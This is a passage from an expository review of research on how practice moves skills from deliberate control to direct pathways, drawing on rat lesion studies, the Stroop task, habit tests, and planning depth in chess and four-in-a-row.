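A simple way to build a direct route is Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger whenever the neurons at both ends are active together. But Hebbian learning strengthens incorrect responses as readily as correct ones. If someone guesses between two buttons, about half of their presses will strengthen the wrong connection. If they follow instructions and press the correct button 97 times out of 100, which is about how accurate Mohr and colleagues' learners were early in practice, only three presses will. A slower system that already produces correct answers can therefore train a faster one.

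In Ashby and colleagues' 2007 theory, the slower system runs through the striatum. As people learn to sort pictures into categories, signals travel from the visual cortex through the striatum and other deep structures to the premotor cortex. Dopamine, which the brain releases after unexpected success, strengthens the connections in this route that led to a correct response. Each correct response also activates visual and premotor neurons together, so the direct connections between them gradually strengthen. Eventually the direct route produces the response first, and the striatum is no longer necessary.

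Ramamoorthy and Verguts gave the prefrontal cortex a similar role in their model of how people follow instructions. A person first holds the rule in mind and uses it to choose each response. As they repeat the task, direct links form between what they see and what they do. Wenke, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* that once these links form, people don't need to keep the instructions as active in working memory.

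Wenke and colleagues' experiment suggests that instructions start the process and practice continues it. Before each block, 25 students learned which button to press for four new symbols. They then responded to a symbol in the middle of the screen and ignored the symbols on either side. The side symbols interfered when they called for the other button, even if the students had never responded to them. But symbols they had responded to interfered more, and the effect of instructions alone faded during the block. In earlier research, instructed symbols stopped interfering when people had a second task that filled working memory, as we would expect if the effect depends on holding the rule in mind.

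A recent study of categorization found a shift like the one these theories predict. Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues scanned 11 adults who practiced sorting pictures of vehicles, first after about 6,000 trials and again after more than 30,000, according to Lehigh University. Early on, the task engaged the prefrontal cortex. After weeks of practice, the temporal cortex had developed its own response to the categories, with direct links to output areas. The sample was small, and the shift doesn't prove that the prefrontal cortex trained the temporal cortex.

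### Why shared representations make tasks collide

*On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, suggests that a task may need its own pathway because tasks that share representations interfere with each other. Theories of control traditionally assume that people can do only one demanding task at a time because a central mechanism has limited capacity. Musslick and colleagues find this strange in a brain with billions of neurons. They think control limits what people do at once to prevent interference, since different tasks often need the same representations.

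Their main example is an experiment Shaffer published in 1975. After a little practice, people did reasonably well at repeating speech aloud while typing a different text that they saw. Even after extensive practice, they found it virtually impossible to type what they heard while reading a different text aloud. Both combinations involve listening, looking, speaking and typing.

Suppose someone hears "table" and sees "river". To repeat one and copy the other, they need the sound of "table" to speak and the letters of "river" to type. When the tasks are swapped, they have to turn the sound of "table" into letters and the letters of "river" into sound. Each representation now has to handle both words at once:

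| Representation | Repeat speech and copy text | Type speech and read text aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | table | table and river |
| Letters | river | river and table |

If the two words mix, the person may say part of the wrong word or type the wrong letters. They can avoid this by finishing one word before starting the next, but then they are no longer doing both tasks at once. Reading is about as automatic as any skill gets, so practice alone isn't enough to prevent this kind of interference.

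The brain could avoid collisions by giving every task its own representations, but learning would be slower. Imagine that it takes 300 trials to learn to tell four unfamiliar symbols apart and another 50 to attach a response to each. Learning to name the symbols then takes 350 trials. Learning to press a key for each symbol takes only 50 more if both tasks use the same representations, but another 350 if they use separate ones, for a total of 700 instead of 400. With separate representations, though, a person could name one symbol while pressing the key for another.

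We therefore expect people to learn new tasks with shared representations and to develop separate ones if they repeatedly have to do those tasks at the same time. This explains why a new task needs control, and why a direct pathway might be worth building even if controlled processing already gives the right answers.

### Does training separate two tasks?

Garner and Dux tested this prediction on 100 people in *Training conquers multitasking costs by dividing task representations in the frontoparietal-subcortical system* (2015). In one task, people pressed a button to show whether a shape was smooth or spiky. In the other, they pressed a button with the other hand to show which of two sounds they had heard. Half practiced these tasks, both separately and together, for 3,024 trials over three sessions. The other half spent the same number of trials searching for a letter T among rotated Ls.

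The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity for the shape task with the pattern for the sound task, before and after training. People whose two patterns moved further apart improved more at doing both tasks together. The patterns separated only in the group that had practiced the two tasks, so repeated scanning can't explain the change (University of Queensland, 2015).

In 2009, Dux and colleagues found the opposite, that two tasks became harder to tell apart with training. The later experiment is better evidence because it was much larger and had a control group. But the results may also differ partly because the tasks did. People in the later experiment pressed buttons in both tasks, whereas those in the earlier one spoke in one of them. Two button-pressing tasks probably share more to begin with, so they may benefit more from separation.

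A separate pathway can lie within the control regions. The separation that predicted improvement occurred in the intraparietal sulcus, the pre-supplementary motor area and the putamen, which is part of the striatum. Garner, Garrido and Dux (2020), in *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, suggest that practice may reduce competition within the frontoparietal system rather than divert a task from it. They compared models of how signals pass between the three regions, and their results pointed to a change in communication between the putamen and the pre-supplementary motor area. They caution that a region they left out of the models could have driven the change.

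In Cox and Riesenhuber's participants, the skill seemed to move out of the frontal cortex, but these participants had practiced about ten times as much. Practice could first separate tasks within control regions and later move them elsewhere, although no study described here has followed the same people through both stages. Georgetown University quotes Cox as saying that two tasks become compatible only if people can train fully separate neural circuits for them. He thinks texting while driving will never be safe because the driver has to look away from the road.

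If training works by separating particular tasks, its benefits should be narrow. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* reports this pattern. People can learn to do a visual task and a spoken task together as well as they do each alone, but *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* found that adding a third task impaired performance again. There is also some evidence that overlap broadens the benefits of training. In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, brain stimulation increased the overlap between representations and helped training carry over to other tasks.

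### Rats that no longer need their motor cortex

Scans can't show whether a practiced pathway is enough on its own, so researchers have tested this by removing part of the brain from trained animals. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Over about a month of training, each rat developed its own elaborate routine of movements to fill the gap. The researchers then removed the rats' motor cortex.

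Removing the motor cortex had no noticeable effect on the trained skill, and the rats performed their individual routines on the first day back. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned such a routine (11 rats with lesions, 15 without; Olveczky, 2015). Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper circuits, which can then produce the movements on their own.

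In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced only the motor-cortex neurons that connect to the dorsolateral striatum, the part of the striatum most involved in movement. Normal rats mastered the task after 18,620 trials on average, but none of the rats with silenced neurons mastered it in 30,000. Silencing the same neurons after training made no difference. When the researchers instead silenced neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum, trained rats lost their routines and went back to ordinary lever pressing.

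The motor cortex therefore helps build the skill by training the striatum, and the route from thalamus to striatum carries it out. In Ashby's theory the roles are reversed, and the striatum trains the cortex. The tasks are very different, and the brain may use both arrangements.

### When a rat also has to stay flexible

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a rat's other tasks affect which pathway it uses in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (2024). Rats earned water by pressing three levers in the right order. Six rats learned only one fixed sequence. Seven others also learned a fixed sequence, but spent three of their four nightly sessions on sequences that changed every six trials. In the first three trials of each new sequence, lights showed them which lever to press next, and in the other three they had to remember the order.

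Before surgery, both groups learned the fixed sequence in a similar number of trials and performed it with similar speed and consistency. The researchers then removed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain.

| Training | Sequence tested | Performance after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence only | Fixed | Back to normal within days in five of six rats |
| Fixed and changing sequences | Changing | No better than chance |
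| Fixed and changing sequences | Fixed | No better than chance |

The sixth rat in the first group had learned to reach the levers in a contorted posture, which may have required finer control. In the second group, performance didn't recover even after extended training. These rats could still press single levers without difficulty, so they hadn't lost the ability to make the movements. In a behavioral test before surgery, the fixed sequence would have looked automatic in both groups, even though only the second group depended on the motor cortex to perform it.

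Mizes and colleagues explain the difference by how well each movement predicts the next. Suppose the fixed sequence is right, center, left. In a rat that performs only this sequence, center always follows right, so the striatum can learn to produce the second press from the first. In the changing sequences, left and center follow right equally often. The striatum then needs information about the lights or the remembered order to produce the correct press, and that information comes through the motor cortex.

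The researchers built a neural network with a cortical part, which received the cues, and a striatal part, which didn't. The striatal part learned to repeat whatever the whole network had done on rewarded trials. When the network trained on a single sequence, the cortical part contributed less and less, and removing it did little harm. When the network also trained on changing sequences, the cortical part remained necessary for both the single sequence and the changing ones.

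Consistent mapping may therefore have to extend beyond the task itself. The second group's fixed sequence never changed, but in their other task the same movements were followed by different ones. The model predicts that this interference would disappear if the two tasks used different movements, such as lever presses and nose pokes. Mizes and colleagues also suggest that the striatum could avoid the interference by representing the same movement differently in each task, much like the separate representations in Musslick and colleagues' theory.

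A past need for flexibility can have a similar effect. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* describes mice that moved from a navigation task with switching rules to a simple one. They adapted quickly and soon performed almost perfectly from the start of each session. But as Mizes and colleagues note, for the simple task these mice needed several cortical areas that mice without the complex training could largely do without. The variety of training tasks also affects what artificial networks store in their weights.

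These experiments don't show that people can do without their frontoparietal control network. The motor cortex isn't part of that network, and rats depend on it much less for basic movement than humans do. Even in rodents, some skills still need the cortex after training. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), trained mice needed cortical activity to reach for and grasp food, a task that requires more dexterity than pressing a lever.

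Mizes and colleagues suggest that storing a movement sequence below the cortex frees the cortex for other work and protects the skill from distraction, but could make the individual movements harder to change or reuse.

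## What brings deliberate control back?

Deliberate control can return to a practiced task when the rules change, when two responses compete, after a mistake, or when someone starts to worry about how well they are doing. The practiced response remains and can still interfere for thousands of trials.

### Changed rules

In the letter-search experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors after 2,100 trials. They told the participants about the swap, who went back to rehearsing the memory set, as they had at the start of training. Even so, the participants detected fewer targets than they had as beginners.

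People had originally needed about 900 trials to detect 90% of targets, but after the swap they needed about 2,100 to get back to that level. They reported rehearsing less after a week of practice with the new rule, so detection was probably becoming automatic again.

A second experiment swapped the targets and distractors for people who had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier studies. Some had always looked for digits among consonants, and others for consonants among digits. They all predicted that the swap would make no difference, and were startled by how hard it made the task. Before the swap, they detected both targets on about 80% of the trials that contained two. Afterwards they detected both on about 20%, with little or no improvement over 12 blocks. The researchers then doubled the display time to 120 ms. Performance improved, but after another 18 blocks there was still no clear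 sign of automatic detection.

After the targets and distractors were reversed, people did worse than beginners because the old targets still drew their attention. When targets and distractors both came from the set that people had practiced detecting, performance was about the same as in ordinary varied search. Every character attracted attention, so the distractors had no advantage over the targets. Controlled search therefore seems to have still worked as well as before, but after a reversal the practiced response to the wrong characters interfered with it.

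### Conflict between responses

In these experiments, the researchers told participants about the change, so they knew they needed control. In everyday life, people often have to notice that themselves. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposes that the brain monitors conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and strengthens control when conflict is high.

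For two competing responses, their measure of conflict comes to

conflict = w × a₁ × a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activity levels of the two responses, and w is how strongly each inhibits the other. If w is 1, the measure gives these values:

| Activity of first response | Activity of second response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

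For a given total activity, conflict is highest when the two responses are equally active. With more than two responses, we add the values for every pair, so three responses at 0.5 produce a conflict of 0.75.

In the Stroop task, when someone names the ink color of the word RED printed in green, the responses "red" and "green" might both start with an activation of 0.5. More support for color naming could raise "green" to 0.9 and lower "red" to 0.1, which would reduce conflict, the product of the two activations, from 0.25 to 0.09. When Botvinick and colleagues weakened the support for color naming in a model of this task, conflict increased, so high conflict can indicate that control is too weak.

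They linked this signal to the anterior cingulate. In a 1998 fMRI experiment, Carter, Braver and colleagues found activity there both when people made errors and when they answered correctly despite strong competition between responses. Botvinick and colleagues also describe a later Stroop experiment in which conflicting trials produced more cingulate activity when they were rare. People are less prepared to ignore the word when it seldom conflicts with the ink color, so the model predicts more conflict when it does.

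Changing a practiced rule has a similar effect. Paus and colleagues trained people to give particular responses to particular stimuli, then changed the pairings. The anterior cingulate was more active with the new pairings, whether people responded with eye movements, button presses or speech.

When practice reduces conflict, as it probably does in verb generation, a monitoring region could become less active while still monitoring, because there is less conflict to detect.

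The original 2001 model can't explain every adjustment people make. Suppose the word BLUE usually appears in blue ink and the word RED usually appears in some other color. Reading then interferes more with naming the ink of BLUE, even when the words come in random order and people can't prepare for each one because they don't know which is next. In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed that the model fails to reproduce this effect because it adjusts support for color naming as a whole. Their version adjusts control for individual items. Some apparent returns of control may therefore depend on what people have learned about a particular stimulus.

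### After an error

People usually respond more slowly on the trial after a mistake, an effect called post-error slowing. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that many mistakes happen when people press a button before they have finished processing the stimulus, and that the correct response becomes active while they are still making the wrong one. Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity from both hands and found that the wrong response and its correction typically overlapped. A characteristic electrical brain response to errors coincided with this overlap.

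If conflict brings back control, people should respond more carefully after an error. Botvinick and colleagues wrote that people tend to be slower and more accurate after an error, but later experiments have found that accuracy often doesn't improve.

*Post-error slowing: an orienting account* (Notebaert et al., 2009) varied how often people made mistakes. People slowed down after whichever outcome was rare, whether mistakes or correct answers. They also slowed down after unusual sounds that had nothing to do with the task, so surprise could cause much of the slowing after mistakes. *Why do we slow down after an error?* (Jentzsch & Dudschig, 2009) found that when the next stimulus came soon after a mistake, people slowed down more but were less accurate, as if processing the mistake had interfered with the next decision.

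Purcell and Kiani (2016) found evidence of both caution and interference when monkeys and people judged the direction of moving dots. After errors, both species waited for more evidence before deciding, but were also less sensitive to it. The two changes roughly canceled out, so decisions were slower but no more accurate. Post-error slowing is therefore good evidence that people register mistakes, but it only weakly supports the idea that the control they bring back improves the next response.

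### Having too little time

An old response can remain ready even when people appear to have learned a new rule. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed an average of 44 trials to learn the new rule, compared with 40 when they had barely practiced the old one. The difference was not significant, so the four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

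People then heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared up to 1.2 seconds before that tone, at an unpredictable time, which controlled how long they had to prepare. With less than about 300 ms, they were guessing. With 300 to 600 ms, people who had practiced for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 300 ms after accurate responses became possible, they did so 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. With more time, they usually pressed the new key, but still occasionally pressed the old one.

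The researchers explained this with a model in which the old response is ready first and the deliberate one replaces it later. For example, suppose the old response is ready after 350 ms and the new one after 500 ms. Someone made to press a key at 250 ms will guess, at 400 ms will press the old key, and at 600 ms will press the new one. Unlike in Logan's race, the slower process can still determine the response if the person hasn't moved yet.

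Another 14 people practiced for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Under time pressure, they pressed the old key even more often. Faster preparation of the old response could explain this, even if the habit was no harder to override. For example, if practice cuts the old response's preparation time from 350 to 300 ms, and the new one still takes 500 ms, the period in which the old response can appear grows from 150 to 200 ms. When the researchers put people's faster preparation into their model, it closely predicted the increase.

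Later experiments found similar effects of time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, extra training made people favor the more practiced behavior when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but this bias was largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* reports that, under time pressure, people with more training took longer to switch away from an old response.

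### When the reward loses its value

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action still depends on the value of its result. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then let it eat its fill of that food, or pair the food with illness, and test whether it still presses the lever. They give no food during the test, because the rat could otherwise learn from each new reward that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Rats press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they often keep pressing, which researchers take as evidence of a habit.

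Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported a similar effect in people. Participants learned to respond for snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days were less likely than those trained for one day to reduce their responses for that snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's, in which longer training did not produce stronger habits.

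| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per stimulus | 33 trials per stimulus |
| Avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per stimulus | 48 or 96 trials per stimulus |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per stimulus | 160 trials per stimulus |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

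In the shock experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on that wrist, leaving the other wrist connected. People responded 74% less to the signal for the disconnected side, but only 2% less to the signal for the other side. Extra training didn't significantly change this difference. In the coin and snack experiments, there was moderate evidence that training had no effect on people's sensitivity to value.

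The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit. Habits may instead have been present in both groups, since participants kept making some responses for results they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. But weak deliberate control could also make someone keep responding, and the test doesn't separate it from a strong habit.

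In another test, contingency degradation, a response that used to produce a reward now prevents it, so someone acting deliberately should stop responding. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test couldn't reliably detect the effect of extended training either.

If time to think hides habits, time pressure should reveal them in devaluation tests too. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups for six days. One group then had to withhold responses that led to a devalued result, and the other had to replace some old responses with new ones. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

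In the group with new responses, the rate of old responses fell by about 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. In the devaluation group, people correctly withheld about 83% of devalued responses even with the least time, and extra time didn't reduce the share they still made. They also withheld many responses that were still worthwhile. After correcting for differences in overall responding, Rafei and colleagues found that habitual behavior fell by 0.06 on a zero-to-one index in the devaluation group and by 0.41 in the group with new responses.

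Some people may also have kept responding because they had forgotten what the response earned. Their knowledge of which result followed each stimulus fell from 93% to 79% during training, although the researchers reminded them before the test. The experiment had no group with minimal practice, so it can't show how much of either effect came from training. But it suggests that habits are easier to detect when people have to replace an old response quickly than when they only have to withhold it.

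### When control makes a skill worse

Bringing back deliberate control can harm a skill that already works well. *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (Beilock and Carr, 2001) found that experienced golfers could describe putting in general in more detail than novices could, but remembered less about the putts they had just taken. With an oddly shaped putter, the experienced golfers remembered more, presumably because they had to pay attention to each stroke again.

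Beilock and Carr then trained beginners to putt in one of three ways. Some practiced normally, some listened for a particular word as they putted, and some practiced in front of a video camera. Afterward, everyone took a test in which their own reward and a partner's depended on how well they did. The first two groups got worse under pressure, but the filmed group didn't. In another experiment, pressure helped people early in practice and harmed them later, unless they had practiced in front of a camera.

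Beilock and Carr concluded that pressure makes people attend to movements they would normally make without step-by-step control, and that practicing in front of a camera gets them used to this attention. Beilock and colleagues tested the effect of attention more directly in 2002 with experienced soccer players. The players dribbled more slowly with their better foot when they had to monitor which side of the foot touched the ball than when they had to listen for a word. Paying attention to the movement helped when they used their weaker foot.

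A rival account holds that pressure distracts people, because worrying uses up working memory they need to control the task. On this account, practice with a distracting word should have protected the golfers, but it didn't. Pressure also didn't impair alphabet arithmetic in Beilock and Carr's experiment, although practiced participants may have remembered many answers and so needed little working memory.

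Distraction does explain some failures. In a 2004 study by Beilock and colleagues, pressure harmed performance on difficult, unfamiliar arithmetic problems, but not on problems that people had practiced heavily. DeCaro and colleagues later found that being watched harmed learning that doesn't depend on explicit rules, while the prospect of a reward harmed learning that relies on working memory. A golfer could therefore choke under pressure by controlling movements too closely, while a student taking an exam could choke because too little working memory is left for the problem.

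### Does control lie idle?

When people perform a practiced task, deliberate control is probably less active but still available, and some monitoring probably continues. Lateral prefrontal regions seem to contribute less to many routine responses, but people can use a new instruction almost immediately. People also react to conflict and errors, which shows that they can detect some problems without anyone telling them.

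The evidence for continuous monitoring is weaker than the evidence that control can return. Experimenters who changed the rules after extensive practice also told participants about the change, while most experiments on conflict and errors used tasks that had not become fully automatic. The rise in cingulo-opercular activity in Mohr and colleagues' experiment is also inconclusive, because it wasn't specific to people learning fixed responses.

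Conflict also can't be the only trigger for deliberate control. A driver who has moved house may turn towards their old home with no competing response active. The conflict measure would then be zero even though the turn was wrong, and the driver might notice the mistake only when the street looked unfamiliar or they reached the old house.

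## Do experts stop searching ahead?

Experts at board games usually keep searching ahead, even though they recognize many good moves at a glance. Board games are useful for studying this because each turn has definite options, so researchers can check how good a move was and estimate how far ahead the player looked. If expertise simply replaced search with stored answers, the way someone remembers that O is nine letters after F instead of counting, we would expect strong players to look ahead less than weak ones and to play almost as well when they have no time to think.

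### Recognizing good moves

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to describe their thoughts as they chose a move. Chase and Simon (1973) report in *Perception in Chess* that de Groot found no gross difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of theirs on bad ones.

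De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, using positions from real games with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

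The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess positions. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master who remembers 20 pieces must have about four per chunk. They argued that this fast perception also brings good moves to mind, which would explain de Groot's result. But they tested only three people, and the task measured memory for positions, not how much players search once a move has come to mind.

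### Quick moves in shogi

In 2011, Xiaohong Wan, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues studied how the brain produces quick moves in shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess. They used fMRI to scan professional and amateur players as they solved some problems quickly and others with more time. On quick problems, professionals had activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that carried out the study, activity was confined to the cerebral cortex in amateurs on all problems and in professionals when they had more time.

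Professionals might have differed from amateurs before they played shogi. *Brain correlates of developing intuition* (Bownds, 2013) quotes a follow-up study that addressed this by training novices on a simple board game for 15 weeks. Caudate activity grew as the novices got better at choosing moves quickly, and it correlated with their performance.

These results fit evidence from rats that the striatum can come to produce a practiced response. But the caudate activity appeared only when players had little time to search. Professionals who had longer to think showed the same broad pattern as amateurs, so they had probably gained a fast way to choose a move and kept the slower one.

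### Fast chess

In blitz chess, players have about five minutes each for a whole game. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the usual time. This suggests that fast processes explain much of the difference between players. It doesn't show that players can do without search, because their ranking would stay the same if blitz weakened everyone's play equally.

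Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, measured how much worse 20 grandmasters played in blitz tournaments than in standard ones, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. A chess program compared each move with the best one it could find and expressed the loss in pawns, so a loss of 1 is roughly as bad as giving away a pawn.

| Measure | Standard | Blitz |
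|---|---|---|
| Average time available per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Share of moves that lost something | 20% | 27% |
| Average loss on those moves | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

The average loss was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. Vidulich and Tsang also discuss a well-known argument for recognition, based on world champion Garry Kasparov's results against several strong opponents at once. His performance rating fell only from 2750 to 2646, but critics pointed out that a player rated 2646 would have ranked about 60th in the world.

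Players also change their minds when they have time. In an experiment by Moxley and colleagues that Vidulich and Tsang describe, players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. The stronger players kept the first move they mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions, but only 22% in difficult ones. Their final moves were better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions.

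Extra time could help for reasons other than search, such as letting players notice a piece they had missed. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues tested the link with search more directly in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), using over 12 million online games. For each position, they had a chess program choose a move after a shallow search and again after a deep one, and measured how much better the second choice was. People thought longer in positions where deeper search improved the move more, and this relationship was stronger in better players. If experts relied only on recognition, they would have little reason to think longer in those positions.

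### Estimating how far ahead people look

De Groot had to rely on what players said, which could leave out steps they took quickly. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead used the moves people chose to estimate how far ahead they searched. In their game, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are almost as simple as those of tic-tac-toe, but about 12 quadrillion positions are possible before the game ends.

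The researchers built a computer model of a player. The model gives each position a quick score by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with space for a fourth. It then builds a tree of possible moves and replies, always extending the line that looks best for both sides and discarding moves that score much worse than the best alternative. On each turn it overlooks some features at random, as a distracted person might. After each extension it has a fixed chance of stopping, and a lower chance of stopping produces a larger tree.

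The researchers estimate how far ahead a person looks by finding the settings that make the model most likely to choose that person's moves. Suppose a tempting move lets the opponent force a win four moves later. The model will often play it with a small tree but usually avoid it with a large one, so a larger tree better fits the moves of someone who keeps avoiding such traps. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the fitted tree, counting both players' moves.

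In the training experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, for about three and a half hours of games in total. Their planning depth increased by about one move between the first and last sessions. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. People's judgment of how much each feature was worth got slightly worse.

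The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Slower play.** People might have searched further only because they took longer, but they played faster in later sessions.
- **Better judgment of positions.** The model might mistake a better sense of which features matter for deeper search. The fitting method could tell the two apart for the features in the model, and other versions of the model gave similar results. People could still have used features that none of the versions included.
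- **A number unrelated to thinking.** If planning depth reflects computation, it should fall when people have less time. In another experiment with 30 people, it was lower with a limit of 5 seconds per move than with 20. Larger fitted trees also went with longer response times.
- **An effect of the laboratory.** Among 1,000 people who played on a phone app in their own time, planning depth rose by nearly one move over 100 games.

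In the time-limit experiment, people searched further with 20 seconds but didn't play any better. A possible explanation from the model is that they also overlooked more features, which canceled out the benefit, but the researchers hadn't predicted this.

The increase in depth with expertise is also more reliable than the estimates of depth. The model estimated that most people search four to six moves ahead, which is more than players reported. It often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, though they still rise with expertise. Comparisons with the original estimates therefore need some caution. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) makes one such comparison, finding that language models search less deeply in their written reasoning than people do in this game.

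A few hours of practice doesn't make someone an expert in the way a chess master is. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) mention a proposal that novices become experts by searching deeper, while pattern recognition separates experts from grandmasters. The four-in-a-row results are consistent with that proposal. Kuperwajs and colleagues also note that there is still no model of human planning in chess as detailed as the one for four-in-a-row.

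### How recognition makes search cheaper

Recognition and deeper search can improve together. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had finished the training and 19 who had never played. The trained players were better at rebuilding the features that the model uses to score positions. The researchers suggest that people who see these features more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Fernand Gobet, a leading defender of the pattern-recognition view, has also argued that larger chunks may make deeper search possible. In *Searching for answers* (2023), Gobet and Waters accept that players of this "relatively simple" game searched more deeply as they improved.

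Recognition can also reduce the number of moves worth considering. A player who considers K moves at every turn and looks N turns ahead has K^N possible sequences to check. The table shows how far ahead a player could look with enough time to check the final positions of 81 sequences, or of 243 after becoming three times as fast.

| Moves considered at each turn | Depth with 81 checks | Depth with 243 checks |
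|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |

In this example, searching three times as fast adds at most one move of depth. Cutting the options at each move from nine to three doubles the depth that 81 checks can cover, from two moves to four. Real players don't extend every line equally, but the same principle applies. By considering fewer options at each move, a master could also examine fewer sequences and still choose better moves. So De Groot's finding that masters consider no more possibilities than weaker players doesn't mean that masters have stopped searching.

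Beginners often don't search thoroughly in games, though the idea that practice replaces search also assumes they do. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes newcomers with a model that searches less deeply than one based on experienced four-in-a-row players. A beginner who can hardly keep track of the board does little searching that practice could replace.

### Reusing parts of old plans

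People can also store part of a plan and search for the rest. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Huys, Lally and colleagues had people plan routes of three to five moves between six locations. Most moves raised or lowered their score only slightly, but three lost 70 points and one, from location 1 to location 2, won 140.

*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) describes three shortcuts that people used. They often ignored routes that began with a large loss, even if a larger gain followed. They divided long routes into shorter pieces, most of which ended with the 140-point move. They also remembered and reused pieces they had already worked out. Which pieces a person reused depended on their early experience of the task.

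Suppose someone has to plan five moves, with two options at each. A full search would cover 2^5 = 32 routes. If they remember a good three-move sequence that starts from a position they can reach in two moves, they only have to search the first two moves, which leaves four routes. When people remembered no useful sequence for their current location, they tended to move one step and try to plan from there.

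The shortcuts worked well but not perfectly. On one five-move problem, the best route earned 70 points by visiting location 1 twice and collecting the large reward both times. People most often chose a route that earned 60, the second-best result.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) describe another mixture in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. In this mixture, people search to a certain depth and then rely on a stored estimate of how good the resulting situation is. Similarly, a chess player might calculate four moves ahead and recognize the resulting position as winning. Under time pressure, people search fewer steps ahead before using the stored estimate.

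### When search survives practice

Search is most likely to disappear when the same problems recur. The route task had only 18 combinations of starting location and number of moves, so with enough practice a person could learn an answer to each. Four-in-a-row and chess have so many options at each turn that nobody could memorize a move for every position.

Chess players memorize standard openings, which occur in many games, but later they regularly face positions they have never seen. A familiar group of pieces may still mean much the same thing each time, so players can learn to recognize it automatically. But the best move also depends on the rest of the board, so the mapping from the group to a move isn't consistent.

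Time limits affect how much players search, but they still do some even in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Chang and Lane in which blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spent a considerable part of their few minutes on selected moves.

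## When does it pay to store answers instead of computing them?

Storing answers is worthwhile when similar problems recur often enough to save more effort than learning the answers takes, and when the stored answers are nearly as good as computed ones. A person or program can also store answers to common problems and compute the rest. Theories of how the brain chooses between stored and computed responses mostly agree that practice favors stored ones, but they disagree about whether planning then stops or continues without affecting behavior.

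### Learning to infer

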